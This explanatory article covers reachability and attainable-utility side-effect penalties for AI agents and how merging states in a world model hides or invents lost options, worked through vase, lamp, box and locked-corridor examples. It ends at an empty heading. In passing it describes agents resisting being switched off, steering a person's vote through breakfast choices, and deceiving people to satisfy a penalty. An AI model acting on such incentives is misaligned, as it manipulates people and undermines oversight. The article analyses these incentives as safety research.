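# How state abstraction in a world model changes which options a reachability penalty counts as lost

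## What does a reachability penalty measure, and what is a state abstraction?

Designers subtract a reachability penalty from an AI agent's reward to discourage side effects, which are changes to the world that the agent's task did not require. The penalty grows with the number of situations that the agent can no longer bring about after acting but would still have been able to bring about had it done nothing. This spares the designer from listing everything the agent should leave alone, which is much harder than stating the task. Computing the penalty takes a world model, which describes the possible states of the world, the available actions and the probability of each next state after each action, though any model small enough to use leaves out some details of the world.

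Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the way, and it walks straight across and breaks the vase. If the world model tracks whether the vase is intact, the states with an intact vase can no longer be reached, and the penalty is large. If the model tracks only the robot's position, every state can still be reached, because the robot can still go anywhere in the room, so the penalty is zero even though the vase is broken.

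### Reachability

These penalties are defined on a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions in reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities don't depend on anything that happened earlier. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, multiplies the value of reaching a state once for every extra step it takes to get there.

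Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a paper they revised in 2019, define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. A run that never arrives contributes 0. The same quantity has a recursive form, which is how one would actually compute it:

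$$R(y;y) = 1, \qquad R(x;y) = \gamma \max_a \sum_z p(z \mid x,a)\, R(z;y) \quad \text{for } x \neq y.$$

The reachability of $y$ is 1 if the agent is already there. Otherwise, it is $\gamma$ times the average reachability of $y$ from the states $z$ that the best action might lead to.

Suppose the robot can glue the vase, and each attempt takes one step and works with probability 0.8. If the robot can try again after a failure, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ the recursion is $R = 0.9\,(0.8 + 0.2R)$, which gives $R \approx 0.88$. If a failed attempt ruins the pieces for good, there is no second try, and $R = 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$.

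When $\gamma = 1$, delay no longer lowers reachability. Krakovna and colleagues show that $R(x;y)$ then reduces to the highest probability, over all policies, of ever arriving at $y$, which is 1 and 0.8 in the two glue cases. An undiscounted penalty therefore ignores damage that the agent is certain to be able to repair, while a discounted one penalizes the delay. Krakovna made the same point on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, when the host asked whether the robot could just mend the vase. She answered that it could, but the intact states would still be less reachable than if the robot had walked around the vase.

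### From reachability to a penalty

An obvious penalty is $1 - R(\text{current};\text{baseline})$, where the baseline is the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing. This measures how hard it is to get back to where things would have been. The trouble, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, is that any irreversible act sends it straight to its maximum of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking ninety-nine others. Their alternative, relative reachability, averages over all states:

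$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\; 0\big).$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, $s'_t$ is the baseline, and $|S|$ is the number of states. Each $s$ in the sum is a target, and an option is a target the agent can still reach.

In a toy version of the vase room, the robot is on the left or the right and the vase is intact or broken, which makes four states. Walking straight across breaks the vase, walking around it does not, and nobody can mend it. The robot starts on the left with the vase intact, and $\gamma = 1$. If it did nothing, all four states would stay within reach. After it walks straight across, it can reach only the two states where the vase is broken. Reachability drops by 1 for each intact-vase state and by 0 for each broken-vase state, so the score, which is the average drop, is 1/2. Walking around the vase scores 0.

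The averaging does make the measure increase with the amount of damage, but the increase slows quickly. If there are a hundred vases, each intact or broken, and we ignore the robot's position, there are $2^{100}$ possible states. Breaking one vase makes half of them unreachable, breaking a second makes a further quarter unreachable, and breaking all hundred brings the score to just under 1.

The score is a difference of two reachabilities because the world loses options even when the agent does nothing. Krakovna's example on AXRP is a person about to eat a sandwich. Once the person eats it, every state that involves the sandwich becomes unreachable, so an agent rewarded simply for keeping states reachable has a reason to take the sandwich away. With the baseline in the formula, those states are unreachable in both terms and the difference is zero. This definition needs a clear notion of doing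 nothing. Toy worlds usually have one, a "no-op" action, but Krakovna acknowledges that the real world does not. The subtraction also makes the score depend on two estimates. An error common to both cancels, but an error in only one can go straight into the penalty.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the target states with a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$, which the designer supplies and which need not have anything to do with the task. Their penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

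$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\,\big|.$$

$Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the best discounted return the agent could get on $R_i$ by taking $a$ now and acting optimally for $R_i$ afterward. The action $\varnothing$ is to do nothing, so the formula includes the baseline. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the sum of the $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards cancel, and subtract $\lambda$ times the result from the task reward. In their revised paper, Krakovna and colleagues express the same idea in terms of states, as the average of $|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)|$ over the auxiliary rewards $r$, where $V_r(s)$ is the attainable utility, the best return on $r$ from $s$.

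Relative reachability is roughly the special case of this in which each state has its own reward function, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the agent cannot collect that reward twice in one episode, and only decreases count. Turner and colleagues also count increases, because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to collect nearly every auxiliary reward than if it had done nothing. A penalty on decreases alone would not penalize this.

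A later version, from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), rewards the agent for its ability to complete possible future tasks. Each task is to reach some goal state, and the agent earns the reward only once an imaginary reference agent, starting from the baseline state, has reached the goal too. In a deterministic world, the value of a task is then the smaller of the two agents' reachabilities, and the incentives are the same as under relative reachability.

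In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans write the common form of these methods as the specified reward minus $\lambda$ times a deviation from the baseline. For relative reachability and attainable utility, that deviation is a weighted sum over things worth being able to reach or do.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out that relative reachability and attainable utility don't account for whose actions make an outcome attainable. An assistant can take away a bystander's influence over what happens without making any state unreachable, and the reachability score would not change even if the world model were perfect.

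### Merging states

Exact relative reachability requires computing the reachability between every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is not tractable in anything more complex than a gridworld, a small world made of squares. The hundred vases alone have about $10^{30}$ combinations. So in practice, using the penalty requires merging states.

A state abstraction is a map $\phi$ that sends each state $s$ of the detailed model, called a fine state, to an abstract state $\phi(s)$. The fine states that share an abstract state form a cell. In the toy vase room, an abstraction that tracks only the robot's position has two cells, left and right. Each cell contains one state with the vase intact and one with it broken.

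The map by itself is not yet a model that anyone can compute with, because the members of a cell may behave differently. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, give each fine state $g$ a weight $\omega(g)$, with the weights in each cell summing to 1, and take the weighted mean:

$$T_A(c,a,c') = \sum_{g \in c} \omega(g) \sum_{g' \in c'} T_G(g,a,g').$$

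The abstract model's probability of moving from cell $c$ to cell $c'$ is a weighted average, over the members of $c$, of the total probability under $T_G$ of landing anywhere in $c'$. The abstraction map does not determine the weights. According to Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, an agent that acts through the abstraction cannot compute this model because it does not know the weights.

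State abstraction is usually meant to make a task easier to solve. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the goal as grouping similar states without changing anything important about the underlying problem. But the problem there is the task, and side effects are, nearly by definition, changes that the task reward ignores. An abstraction that works perfectly for crossing rooms therefore need not distinguish an intact vase from a broken one.

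Merging states alters a reachability score by changing the list of targets and their weights, the transitions, and the information a policy can act on.

Relative reachability has one equally weighted term per state, so merging states changes the sum. In the position-only model of the vase room, both cells are reachable before and after the accident, so the score is 0, compared with 1/2 in the fine model. Merging only the two broken-vase states leaves three targets, two of which the robot can no longer reach, so the score for the same behavior rises to 2/3. A merged cell is also easier to reach than any one of its members, since reaching any member counts. Krakovna regards the choice of representation and the weights on targets as places where human preferences can enter the measure.

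Attainable utility has the same weakness. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 per step while the vase is intact, with $\gamma = 0.9$. In the fine model, its attainable utility is 10 before the accident and 0 after. The position-only model cannot represent this reward, so it averages the reward over the intact and broken states. With equal weights, each cell gives 1/2 per step, so the attainable utility is 5 everywhere and the difference is 0.

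*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives a five-state example of how merging states affects transitions. From state 1, action $a$ leads to state 2a and action $b$ leads to state 2b. State 2a then leads to state 3, and 2b leads to state 4. If 2a and 2b are merged, the probability of moving from the merged state to state 3 is 1 if the agent took $a$ in state 1 and 0 if it took $b$. The merged process is therefore no longer Markov, and a range of abstract models fits the same abstraction, each with different weights on 2a and 2b.

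Suppose we apply a reachability penalty to this example, with a do-nothing action added, states 3 and 4 made dead ends, and $\gamma = 1$. An agent that waits in state 1 can still reach 3 with certainty, but after action $b$ it cannot reach 3 at all, so the true loss for that target is 1. In the abstract model with equal weights, the chance of reaching 3 from the merged state is 1/2. The chance from state 1 is also 1/2, since both actions lead to the merged state. The model therefore underestimates baseline reachability by 1/2 and overestimates current reachability by 1/2, which makes the abstract loss zero.

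Kandemir and Çelikok call a policy $\phi$-measurable if it depends on the fine state only through $\phi$, so it treats all states in a cell alike. $R$ is a maximum over policies, so allowing only $\phi$-measurable ones can lower it or leave it unchanged. Suppose a robot may be in either of two storerooms, one with its exit on the left and one with its exit on the right, and a step the wrong way leaves it where it was. If the abstraction keeps the rooms separate and $\gamma = 0.9$, the reachability of the corridor is 0.9 from both. If the abstraction merges them, a policy that always goes left gets out of only one. A policy that flips a coin at every step eventually gets out of both, for a reachability of about 0.82. Whether a penalty should use 0.9 or 0.82 depends on whether the robot can tell the storerooms apart when it is in one.

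These changes can make the score wrong in either direction. A hidden loss is an option that the agent has lost according to the fine model but that the abstract score counts as kept, such as the intact vase in the position-only model or state 3 after action $b$. An invented loss is an option that the agent has kept according to the fine model but that the abstract score counts as lost. For example, suppose a model lumps together the far side of an ordinary door and the far side of a door that locks behind you, and lists only the moves that work in both places. A robot that steps through the ordinary door then appears to have lost the room it came from, although it could walk back. Both definitions rely on the fine model, which may have gaps of its own.

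Hidden losses are the more obvious danger, since the agent can break things without being penalized. Invented losses do harm less directly, by making the agent avoid harmless actions. A designer who gets frustrated with this will scale the penalty down, which also reduces it for real losses. Even a bisimulation, which merges states only if they have the same probabilities of moving to each cell, can hide losses. The position-only model is a bisimulation and predicts the robot's position perfectly, but its list of targets still doesn't include the vase.

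This matters for verification, particularly for proposals for guaranteed-safe AI, in which a verifier would check an AI system against a formal world model. If that model is abstract, a proof about it covers only the penalty computed from the abstract states. A verifier could correctly prove that the robot's penalty in the position-only room is always zero, whether or not the vase is broken.

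## How does the choice of which states to distinguish change the score?

Suppose the model of the toy vase room tracks whether a lamp is on or off instead of the robot's position. The robot can switch the lamp at any time, but the vase still can't be repaired. As before, $\gamma = 1$. The baseline is the room's initial state, with the vase intact and the lamp on. Breaking the vase makes 2 of the 4 target states unreachable, so the score is again 1/2.

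The table below keeps the room and the accident fixed and changes only the list of states in the world model.

| What the model distinguishes | States with an intact vase | States with a broken vase | Score for breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase and lamp | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Vase only | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Lamp only | not represented | not represented | 0 |
| Vase, and the lamp only while the vase is intact | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
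| Vase, and the lamp only once the vase is broken | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Vase and lamp, with nine positions for an intact vase | 18 | 2 | 18/20 |

The lamp-only model gives the accident a score of zero, as the position-only model did earlier. The other models all give it a positive score, but those scores differ by a factor of nearly three. If a model has $m$ states with an intact vase and $n$ with a broken one, and the robot can move freely within each group, the score is $m/(m+n)$. A modeler can therefore get any fraction between 0 and 1 by choosing $m$ and $n$.

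Each of these models is reasonable. For instance, it is natural to group all the failures into one state, which raises the score to 2/3.

Leaving out the lamp doesn't change the score, because the lamp has the same two settings whether or not the vase is broken, so including it doubles both $m$ and $n$. The distortion comes from details that exist only when the vase is intact or only when it is broken. Real objects have many such details. For example, an intact vase can hold flowers, and shards can lie in many different patterns.

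The score also depends on whether the robot can move between the variants. The 18/20 holds only if the robot can carry the vase to any of the nine positions. Suppose the model distinguishes nine colors instead, and the robot can't repaint the vase. The baseline then reaches only two of the states with an intact vase, so breaking the vase loses 2 of the 20 states and the score is 1/10. Now suppose the model splits the broken states instead, and the robot can choose which of nine patterns the shards fall into but can't rearrange them afterward. The baseline reaches all twenty states, and the robot reaches only two after breaking the vase. The score is 18/20 again, but sixteen of the eighteen lost states are other ways of having broken the vase.

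Adjusting $\lambda$, the factor that scales the penalty, would correct for a change of model that multiplied every score by the same amount, but a change of model can also reorder the scores. Suppose the robot can also smash the lamp, so that the lamp is on, off or smashed and the room has six states. Breaking the vase loses 3 of 6 targets and smashing the lamp loses 4 of 6, so a robot that has to do one or the other will break the vase. If the model distinguishes nine positions for the intact vase, there are thirty states. Breaking the vase now loses 27 of them and smashing the lamp loses 20, so the robot smashes the lamp. No value of $\lambda$ reverses this choice, because $\lambda$ multiplies both scores.

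Weighting the target states would correct for splitting one state into several. *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018), the first version of the paper that defines the measure, suggests a weight $w_s$ for each state, which the agent could learn from human feedback. If each of the nine positions gets a ninth of the weight of the state it came from, the score for breaking the vase goes back to 1/2. But someone first has to recognize that the nine positions are versions of the same state.

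The same paper offers a softer alternative to merging, for worlds so large that the agent may never hit a target state exactly. It uses a distance $\delta$ between states and gives partial credit for getting close:

$$R_{1,\delta}(x;s) = \max_\pi \lim_{k\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\delta(S_k^\pi,\,s)}\right],$$

where $S_k^\pi$ is the state the agent is in after following policy $\pi$ for $k$ steps from $x$. At distance 0, arriving at one state is as good as arriving at the other. If every distance between different states is infinite, the formula reduces to ordinary reachability. This changes how reachable each target is but leaves the number of targets alone. Setting the distances among the nine vase positions to 0 therefore doesn't repair the 18/20, because the average still has twenty terms and eighteen of them still fall from 1 to 0.

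The same paper's appendix gives an example with two vases, each intact or broken, which makes four states. If the robot has broken vase 1 and both vases are intact in the baseline, the score is 1/2. If only vase 2 is broken in the baseline, the score is 1/4, because the only state reachable from the baseline but not from the robot's state is the one in which vase 2 alone is broken. Merging states that have the same number of broken vases leaves three states, and the scores become 1/3 and 0. The score of 0 is right if the vases are interchangeable, but it misses a loss if vase 1 was an heirloom.

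### Detail that the agent cannot bring back

Adding detail to the model can also make earlier states unreachable. Suppose the model of the vase-and-lamp room includes a step counter that runs from 0 to 10, which makes 44 states. The counter only goes up, so after one step the starting state is unreachable, whatever the robot did. A penalty based on whether the robot can return to the start, $1 - R(\text{current};\text{start})$, is then 1 whether the robot breaks the vase, switches the lamp or waits, so it has no effect on what the robot chooses.

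Relative reachability does much better here because the counter has the same value in the baseline. Waiting scores 0. Switching the lamp on the first step scores 2/44, since the robot is then slightly too late for a couple of states that it could have reached on time from the baseline. Breaking the vase on the first step scores 19/44, close to the 22/44 it would score in the model without a counter.

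The cancellation isn't complete, though, because states with earlier counter readings add nothing to the loss but still count in the denominator. They add nothing because neither the robot nor the baseline can reach them. Breaking the vase therefore scores lower the later it happens, 11/44 on step 5 but 3/44 on step 9.

A similar case arose in a gridworld built by Krakovna and her co-authors to test for interference, the problem in the sandwich example. A dish of sushi rides a conveyor belt, moving one square after each of the agent's actions, until a human eats it at the end. The agent gets no reward for touching the dish. In the 2018 experiments, agents that used the starting state as their baseline took the sushi off the belt. *AI Safety* (Krakovna, 2018), a short article on those experiments, reports this behavior for the irreversibility penalty in particular. But on AXRP in 2021, Krakovna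 said that this penalty gives the agent no incentive to take the sushi. The agent can never return the dish to the start of the belt and also be in the right place itself, she explained, so the starting state is unreachable whatever it does and the penalty is constant. The two accounts conflict unless the environment or the penalty changed in between. The later account matches the prediction from the step-counter arithmetic.

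The Box gridworld shows the same weakness in a world without a clock. A box stands between the agent and its goal, and the agent can push it but not pull it. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 per move. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, and the agent can't get it out. A route two moves longer pushes the box to the right, and the agent can still push it back. A separate performance score, which the agent never sees, subtracts 10 points if the box ends up in the corner, so the long route scores 43 and the short one 35.

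Pushing the box to the right is not strictly reversible, because the agent can push the box back but then ends up on the other side of it. Once the box has moved at all, the agent and the box can't both return to where they began. Krakovna and colleagues found that the penalty for not being able to return was therefore at its maximum on either route, and the agent took the short one. Krakovna calls this the "what the hell effect", and the same flaw meant that breaking ninety-nine more vases added no penalty. At high penalty weights, the agent's performance failed to settle within 20,000 episodes.

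Relative reachability penalizes pushing the box into the corner more than pushing it to the right, because the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, while the push to the right leaves most of those states reachable. The agent reached the best possible performance, 43, for penalty weights from 0.05 to 2. The 2020 paper on future tasks by Krakovna and colleagues repeats the point that rewarding reversibility fails to prevent side effects when the task itself requires an irreversible action.

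Whether the return test fails depends on what the state includes. If the test checked only whether the box could return to its square, regardless of the agent's position, pushing right would pass and pushing into the corner would fail, so coarser states would have been enough to fix it. The 2018 experiments did include a version that ignored the agent's position, but for a different penalty, the distance between the current and baseline values of the state variables. It didn't help there, because moving the box one square down counts as the same distance as moving it one square right.

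Relative reachability handles a chaotic world worse than it handles a clock. Lindner and colleagues point out that where tiny disturbances grow, even a trivial action leads to a state fundamentally different from the one that follows doing nothing. Suppose the weather in the vase-and-lamp world takes one of three courses depending on whether the robot's first action is to wait, switch the lamp or break the vase, and that the courses never meet again. If the model records the weather, there are twelve states after the first step, four for each course. If the robot waits, it can still reach the four states of that course. If it switches the lamp, it ends up on another course and loses all four, so it scores 4/12, the same as if it had broken the vase. The subtraction helped with the clock because the robot and the baseline shared most of their future states, but here they share none.

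A model that leaves out the weather gives sensible scores, 0 for the lamp and 1/2 for the vase, and so does a distance $\delta$ that ignores the weather.

With the weather in the model, lowering $\lambda$ doesn't help much. Lindner and colleagues explain that at a high $\lambda$ the agent does nothing, and at a low one it acts but the penalty can't separate real damage from chaotic noise. How much this matters depends on which actions set off the chaos. It is tolerable if firing weapons does, because the agent seldom needs to fire them, but not if walking does. The problem gets worse as agents improve, since an agent with a good enough physics engine can foresee differences that a weaker one would miss.

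The obvious remedy is to use coarser states, which Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein recommended in a 2017 paper on low-impact AI. In an example that Lindner and colleagues take from them, an agent that forecasts demand for an online shop should model totals rather than individual customers. Lindner and colleagues see two limits to this approach. First, some chaotic differences, such as those in the weather, are large enough to show up even in coarse features. Second, an advanced system may benefit from refining its own features, and the designer would then no longer control how fine they are.

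Ignoring butterfly effects in the penalty also creates a risk, Krakovna said on AXRP, because an agent can deliberately use them to get what it wants. Her example was an agent that serves apricots to someone who wanted biscuits for breakfast, because the apricots will lead him to vote a certain way. She had no settled answer but thought that requiring agents to act in ways people can understand might remove some of the incentive.

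### The bucket of water

Someone has to choose the list of states that the score depends on, and in 2019 several researchers argued about whether anyone could do so without consulting human values. In an example from Armstrong, a robot is crossing a shallow pool with a bucket of water standing at the edge, and its fastest route is to run straight through and kick the bucket in. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool. Whether the robot can undo the kick depends on whether the list treats water with different balances of salts as different states.

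Suppose an agent empties a bucket of water into a pool. If people care only about the amount of water, the agent can refill the bucket from the pool. If someone had balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring them is possible but takes a lot of work. If it was the last bathwater of a widow's late husband, it can't be recovered. The physical event is the same in all three cases, but the original state is easy to reach in the first, slow to reach in the second and unreachable in the third.

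Armstrong also rejected the cautious answer of never touching the bucket. Nearly everything a robot does is irreversible by some standard, so a robot that respected all the standards would never act. Kicking the bucket is sometimes fine and sometimes necessary, and he argued that only human preferences separate these cases.

Krakovna replied that a designer can put such preferences in through the overall weight on the penalty or through the weights on particular targets. The overall weight should be low if, say, the robot is running to put out a fire on the far side of the pool. She didn't think a measure had to be free of human values, as long as it needed less information about them than learning them in full would. A designer might not need to ask anyone for that information. Lindner and colleagues describe a method by Shah and colleagues that infers what people care about from the current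 state of the world, assuming that people have arranged it to suit themselves. Armstrong said that he and Krakovna agreed, and that his claim had been that low impact requires some human preferences, not all of them.

Earlier that year, Krakovna had listed a related problem first among her doubts about impact measures. She expected that in the real world, things nobody cares about, such as heat, air currents and the positions of air molecules, would dominate these measures. Her main example was attainable utility with randomly chosen auxiliary rewards, because most random rewards would reward particular arrangements of air.

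A small calculation shows how this would happen. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives every state an independent random value between 0 and 1, and the robot settles in the best state it can reach. With two states, vase intact and vase broken, the best value is 2/3 on average before the accident and 1/2 after it, a drop of 1/6. If the model also distinguishes a thousand arrangements of the air, and the robot can produce any of them, the average best value is 2000/2001 before the accident and 1000/1001 after it, a drop of about 0.0005. The robot has lost half of its states, but the other half contains an arrangement of air that is nearly as good. If the air drifts by itself and the robot collects the average over all thousand arrangements, the drop is still only about 0.005. Relative reachability would stay at 1/2 if the robot could control the air, for the same reason that the lamp made no difference.

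An agent that can't perceive air molecules can't distinguish their arrangements, so limited senses would remove much of the irrelevant detail. Krakovna recognized this, but also saw a problem with relying on it. People can't see every poisonous gas. If a designer limited the agent to what humans perceive, it would treat a room with an invisible poisonous gas and a room without it as the same state, and it would receive no penalty for filling the room with gas.

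To explain which representations would be acceptable, she described a chain of levels, each a function of the one before. The first level is microstates, such as the position of every quark. The agent receives observations of these, such as pixels. A coarse-graining groups the observations into macrostates, which are then broken down into features, such as the color of a vase. The impact measure uses the macrostates.

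Krakovna then considered only representations consistent with the true human reward, meaning they never merge two microstates that differ in that reward. She called a measure representation-invariant if it gives the same result for all of these representations. The restriction is necessary because otherwise they would include the representation that merges everything into a single state, where every measure is always 0.

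She claimed that attainable utility and relative reachability are representation-invariant if and only if the designer defines them over the coarsest representation in the set, with relative reachability taking sets of states as targets.

With attainable utility, the effect depends on which auxiliary rewards the designer picks. Suppose people care whether there is a vase in the room but not what color it is. An auxiliary reward for having a vase carries over unchanged to a finer model that distinguishes green vases from blue ones, since both colors earn it. But a designer who starts from the finer model may pick a reward for blue vases only, which can't be defined in the coarser model. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, permanently painting the vase green then cuts the attainable utility for the blue-vase reward from 10 to 0, while that for the any-vase reward stays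 at 10.

When targets are single states, the relative reachability score depends on which states the model distinguishes, as the vase-and-lamp table shows. If people care about both the vase and the lamp, the coarsest consistent model has four states and the score is 1/2. Distinguishing the nine positions raises it to 18/20. Krakovna fixes this by letting a target be a set of states. Each of the four original states becomes a set of fine states, and the robot reaches the target if it reaches any state in the set. Breaking the vase then loses 2 of 4 targets, however many positions the fine model contains.

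The repair works only if the list of sets comes from the coarse model. Suppose a designer instead used every non-empty set of states as a target. In the four-state model, breaking the vase loses 3 of the 15 sets, the ones that contain no broken-vase state, for a score of 1/5. In the twenty-state model, the same rule gives just under 1/4. Under the claim, a list of targets keeps its meaning when someone adds detail to the model, which is useful, but the list has to be right beforehand. A merged model that agrees with the reward can also get the transitions wrong, and merging can create routes that don't exist.

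Turner's post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019) argues that discussions of impact shouldn't start from world states, because impact is something that happens to agents. An event has a high impact on someone if it changes how well they can get what they want. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would change the state of the world enormously but matter to no one. People can also feel the impact of a large bonus at work without knowing what things are made of. They do need a description of the world that can express what they care about, which would be impossible if it merged everything into one state. Beyond that, the details of the description shouldn't matter.

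In the earlier exchanges, Turner had similarly said that outside toy worlds he meant to define his penalty on what the agent observes, without a list of world states. He also expected it to work even with crude auxiliary rewards, because gaining power, like avoiding being switched off, raises nearly all of them. He said his robot would walk around the bucket.

Krakovna answered this in the discussion of the bucket, before Turner published the post. Attainable utility may well give the same result for every representation consistent with the true reward. But a value-agnostic measure uses no information about human preferences, so its designer can't know whether the representation in use is one of these. If it isn't, the penalty may be the same for kicking over a valuable bucket and a worthless one.

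A commenter on Turner's post, riceissa, raised much the same objection, that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values and of the concepts people use to judge impact in this sense. Turner answered that his theory describes why people find things impactful, and that he had not yet said what anyone should build. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, thought that rough values might be enough. He wrote that optimizing a slightly wrong reward could be catastrophic, but using slightly wrong rewards to measure impact need not be. He cited a finding in Turner's earlier paper that the penalty tends to preserve an agent's ability to pursue the correct reward even when the auxiliary set doesn't include it.

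John Wentworth also pointed out that what people want depends on variables in their own model of the world, and some of these, such as ghosts, may correspond to nothing. If the penalty protects how well people expect to do, an agent can satisfy it by deceiving them. The penalty could instead protect how well they actually do, but it is unclear what that means for someone who wants happy ghosts. TurnTrout granted that the formal definitions weren't ready to serve as an explicit objective, and said the method is meant instead to penalize behavior that catastrophically disempowers people.

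That aim explains a good part of the disagreement. If the worry is an agent that seizes control of everything, the choice of states matters less because almost any auxiliary reward will reflect the change. But Krakovna's objection holds when the worry is about a particular object, such as a vase or a bucket, because the reward then has to be about that object.

Later evidence fits this reading. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner et al., 2020) reports that a single auxiliary reward, learned without supervision, was enough to discourage side effects in environments larger than the early gridworlds. This is good evidence that the penalty can be useful without anyone writing out human values. But a reward learned this way can depend only on what the system observes, so it doesn't protect anything the observations leave out, such as the gas.

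On AXRP, Krakovna said a measure that is both value-agnostic and useful is probably impossible, a point she credited to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. She wasn't sure how much she liked the bucket example, but she accepted its conclusion. She advised making the representation as coarse as possible while still capturing differences in the human reward. She hoped that an agent trained on tasks people set, such as a household assistant, would develop suitable features by itself, though she had not tried it. She also thought such features might make separate weights on the targets unnecessary.

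The vase-and-lamp room gives some reason to doubt that last suggestion, although her rule does determine the score. For someone who cares only whether the vase is intact, the coarsest model has two states, and breaking the vase scores 1/2. If this person also has a faint preference about which of the nine positions the vase stands in, the reward differs between positions, so the rule keeps all nine apart and the score rises to 9/10. The rule treats tiny and enormous differences in reward the same way, and only weights on the targets could distinguish them.

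## How can merging states add or remove a way back?

Even with the right list of targets, a merged model can be wrong about which of them the agent can reach. Suppose an agent is in a room, $u$, that contains a key, and the door locks when the agent leaves. The agent enters the corridor in state $c_1$ if it takes the key and in state $c_2$ if it doesn't. It needs the key to go back into the room or to open a vault, $g$, at the end of the corridor, and it can't get the key once it is locked out. The abstraction merges $c_1$ and $c_2$ into one cell, $c$, which means "in the corridor".

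The targets are the room, the corridor (in either state) and the vault, and they stay the same throughout so that the choice of targets doesn't affect the comparison. The baseline is the agent still in the room, and $\gamma = 1$ for now. The agent can reach all three targets from the room and from $c_1$, so the penalty for leaving with the key is 0. From $c_2$ it can reach only the corridor, so leaving without the key loses two of the three targets and the penalty is 2/3.

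No model with a single corridor state can reproduce the true scores of 0 and 2/3. Both exits lead to $c$, so both get the same score, whatever the model allows an agent in $c$ to do. That shared score is off by at least 1/3 for one of the exits. If picking up the key takes the agent one step, it will leave the key behind however large $\lambda$ is, because the penalty is the same either way.

### Three models of the corridor

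The designer still has to decide what an agent in $c$ can do. In an optimistic model, an agent in a cell can do whatever it could do in any of the cell's member states. An agent in $c_1$ can get back to the room and into the vault, so the model lets an agent in $c$ do both. All three targets are then reachable from the corridor as well as from the room, and both exits score 0. For the agent without the key, the penalty therefore misses the loss of two targets.

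In a pessimistic model, an action is possible from a cell only if it is possible from every state in that cell. An agent in $c_2$ is stuck, so an agent in $c$ is stuck too. The baseline uses the same model, so the vault is also unreachable from the room, because the agent can leave the room but then get no further. Leaving therefore makes only the room less reachable, and both exits score 1/3. That score is too high for leaving with the key, because the agent could go back, and too low for leaving without it, because the agent has really lost access to the vault, which the model already counted as unreachable.

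The score is reachability from the baseline minus reachability from the current state. Pessimism about what the agent can do therefore doesn't make the score cautious, because underestimating reachability from the baseline lowers the score. A designer who never wants to understate the loss has to use an optimistic estimate for the baseline and a pessimistic one for the current state.

Both models come from software verification, where people call them the "may" and "must" abstractions. In *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement*, Păsăreanu, Pelánek and Visser (2007) define a may move from cell $A$ to cell $B$ as one that some member of $A$ can make to some member of $B$, and a must move as one that every member of $A$ can make to some member of $B$. A chain of must moves is therefore always a real path, because the agent can make the next move wherever in a cell it lands.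 A chain of may moves might not be. According to *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013), the must model can miss real behaviors and the may model can contain spurious ones.

Program verification usually aims to show that a program never reaches a bad state, so extra routes created by merging states are a safe error that can only raise false alarms. With a reachability penalty, an extra route from the current state is dangerous because it makes a lost option look reachable.

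The averaged model takes a weighted mean over the members of each cell. Suppose that trying a locked door without the key does nothing, and give $c_1$ and $c_2$ a weight of 1/2 each. Then an agent in $c$ that tries the vault gets in with probability 1/2 and otherwise is still in $c$, where it can try again. This gives

$$R(c;g) = \gamma\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 R(c;g)\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad R(c;g) = \frac{\gamma}{2-\gamma}.$$

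With $\gamma = 1$ this is 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it is about 0.82, while the true values are 0.9 with the key and 0 without it. The same calculation applies to getting back into the room. The table gives each model's scores for the two exits, using that model for both the baseline and the current state.

| Model | With the key, $\gamma=1$ | Without it, $\gamma=1$ | With the key, $\gamma=0.9$ | Without it, $\gamma=0.9$ |
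|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine model | 0 | 2/3 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Optimistic | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Pessimistic | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Averaged, equal weights | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The averaged model gives exactly the same scores as the optimistic model without discounting, and its scores stay close to those with discounting.

Whether $c_1$ and $c_2$ are merged can depend on how the modeler defines the actions, even though the corridor is the same. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) requires all states in a cell to have the same available actions and splits any cell that breaks this rule. If the model lists "enter the vault" as an action that exists only in $c_1$, the rule separates $c_1$ from $c_2$ and all the scores are correct. If it lists "try the vault door" in both states, the rule allows the merger.

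### False routes

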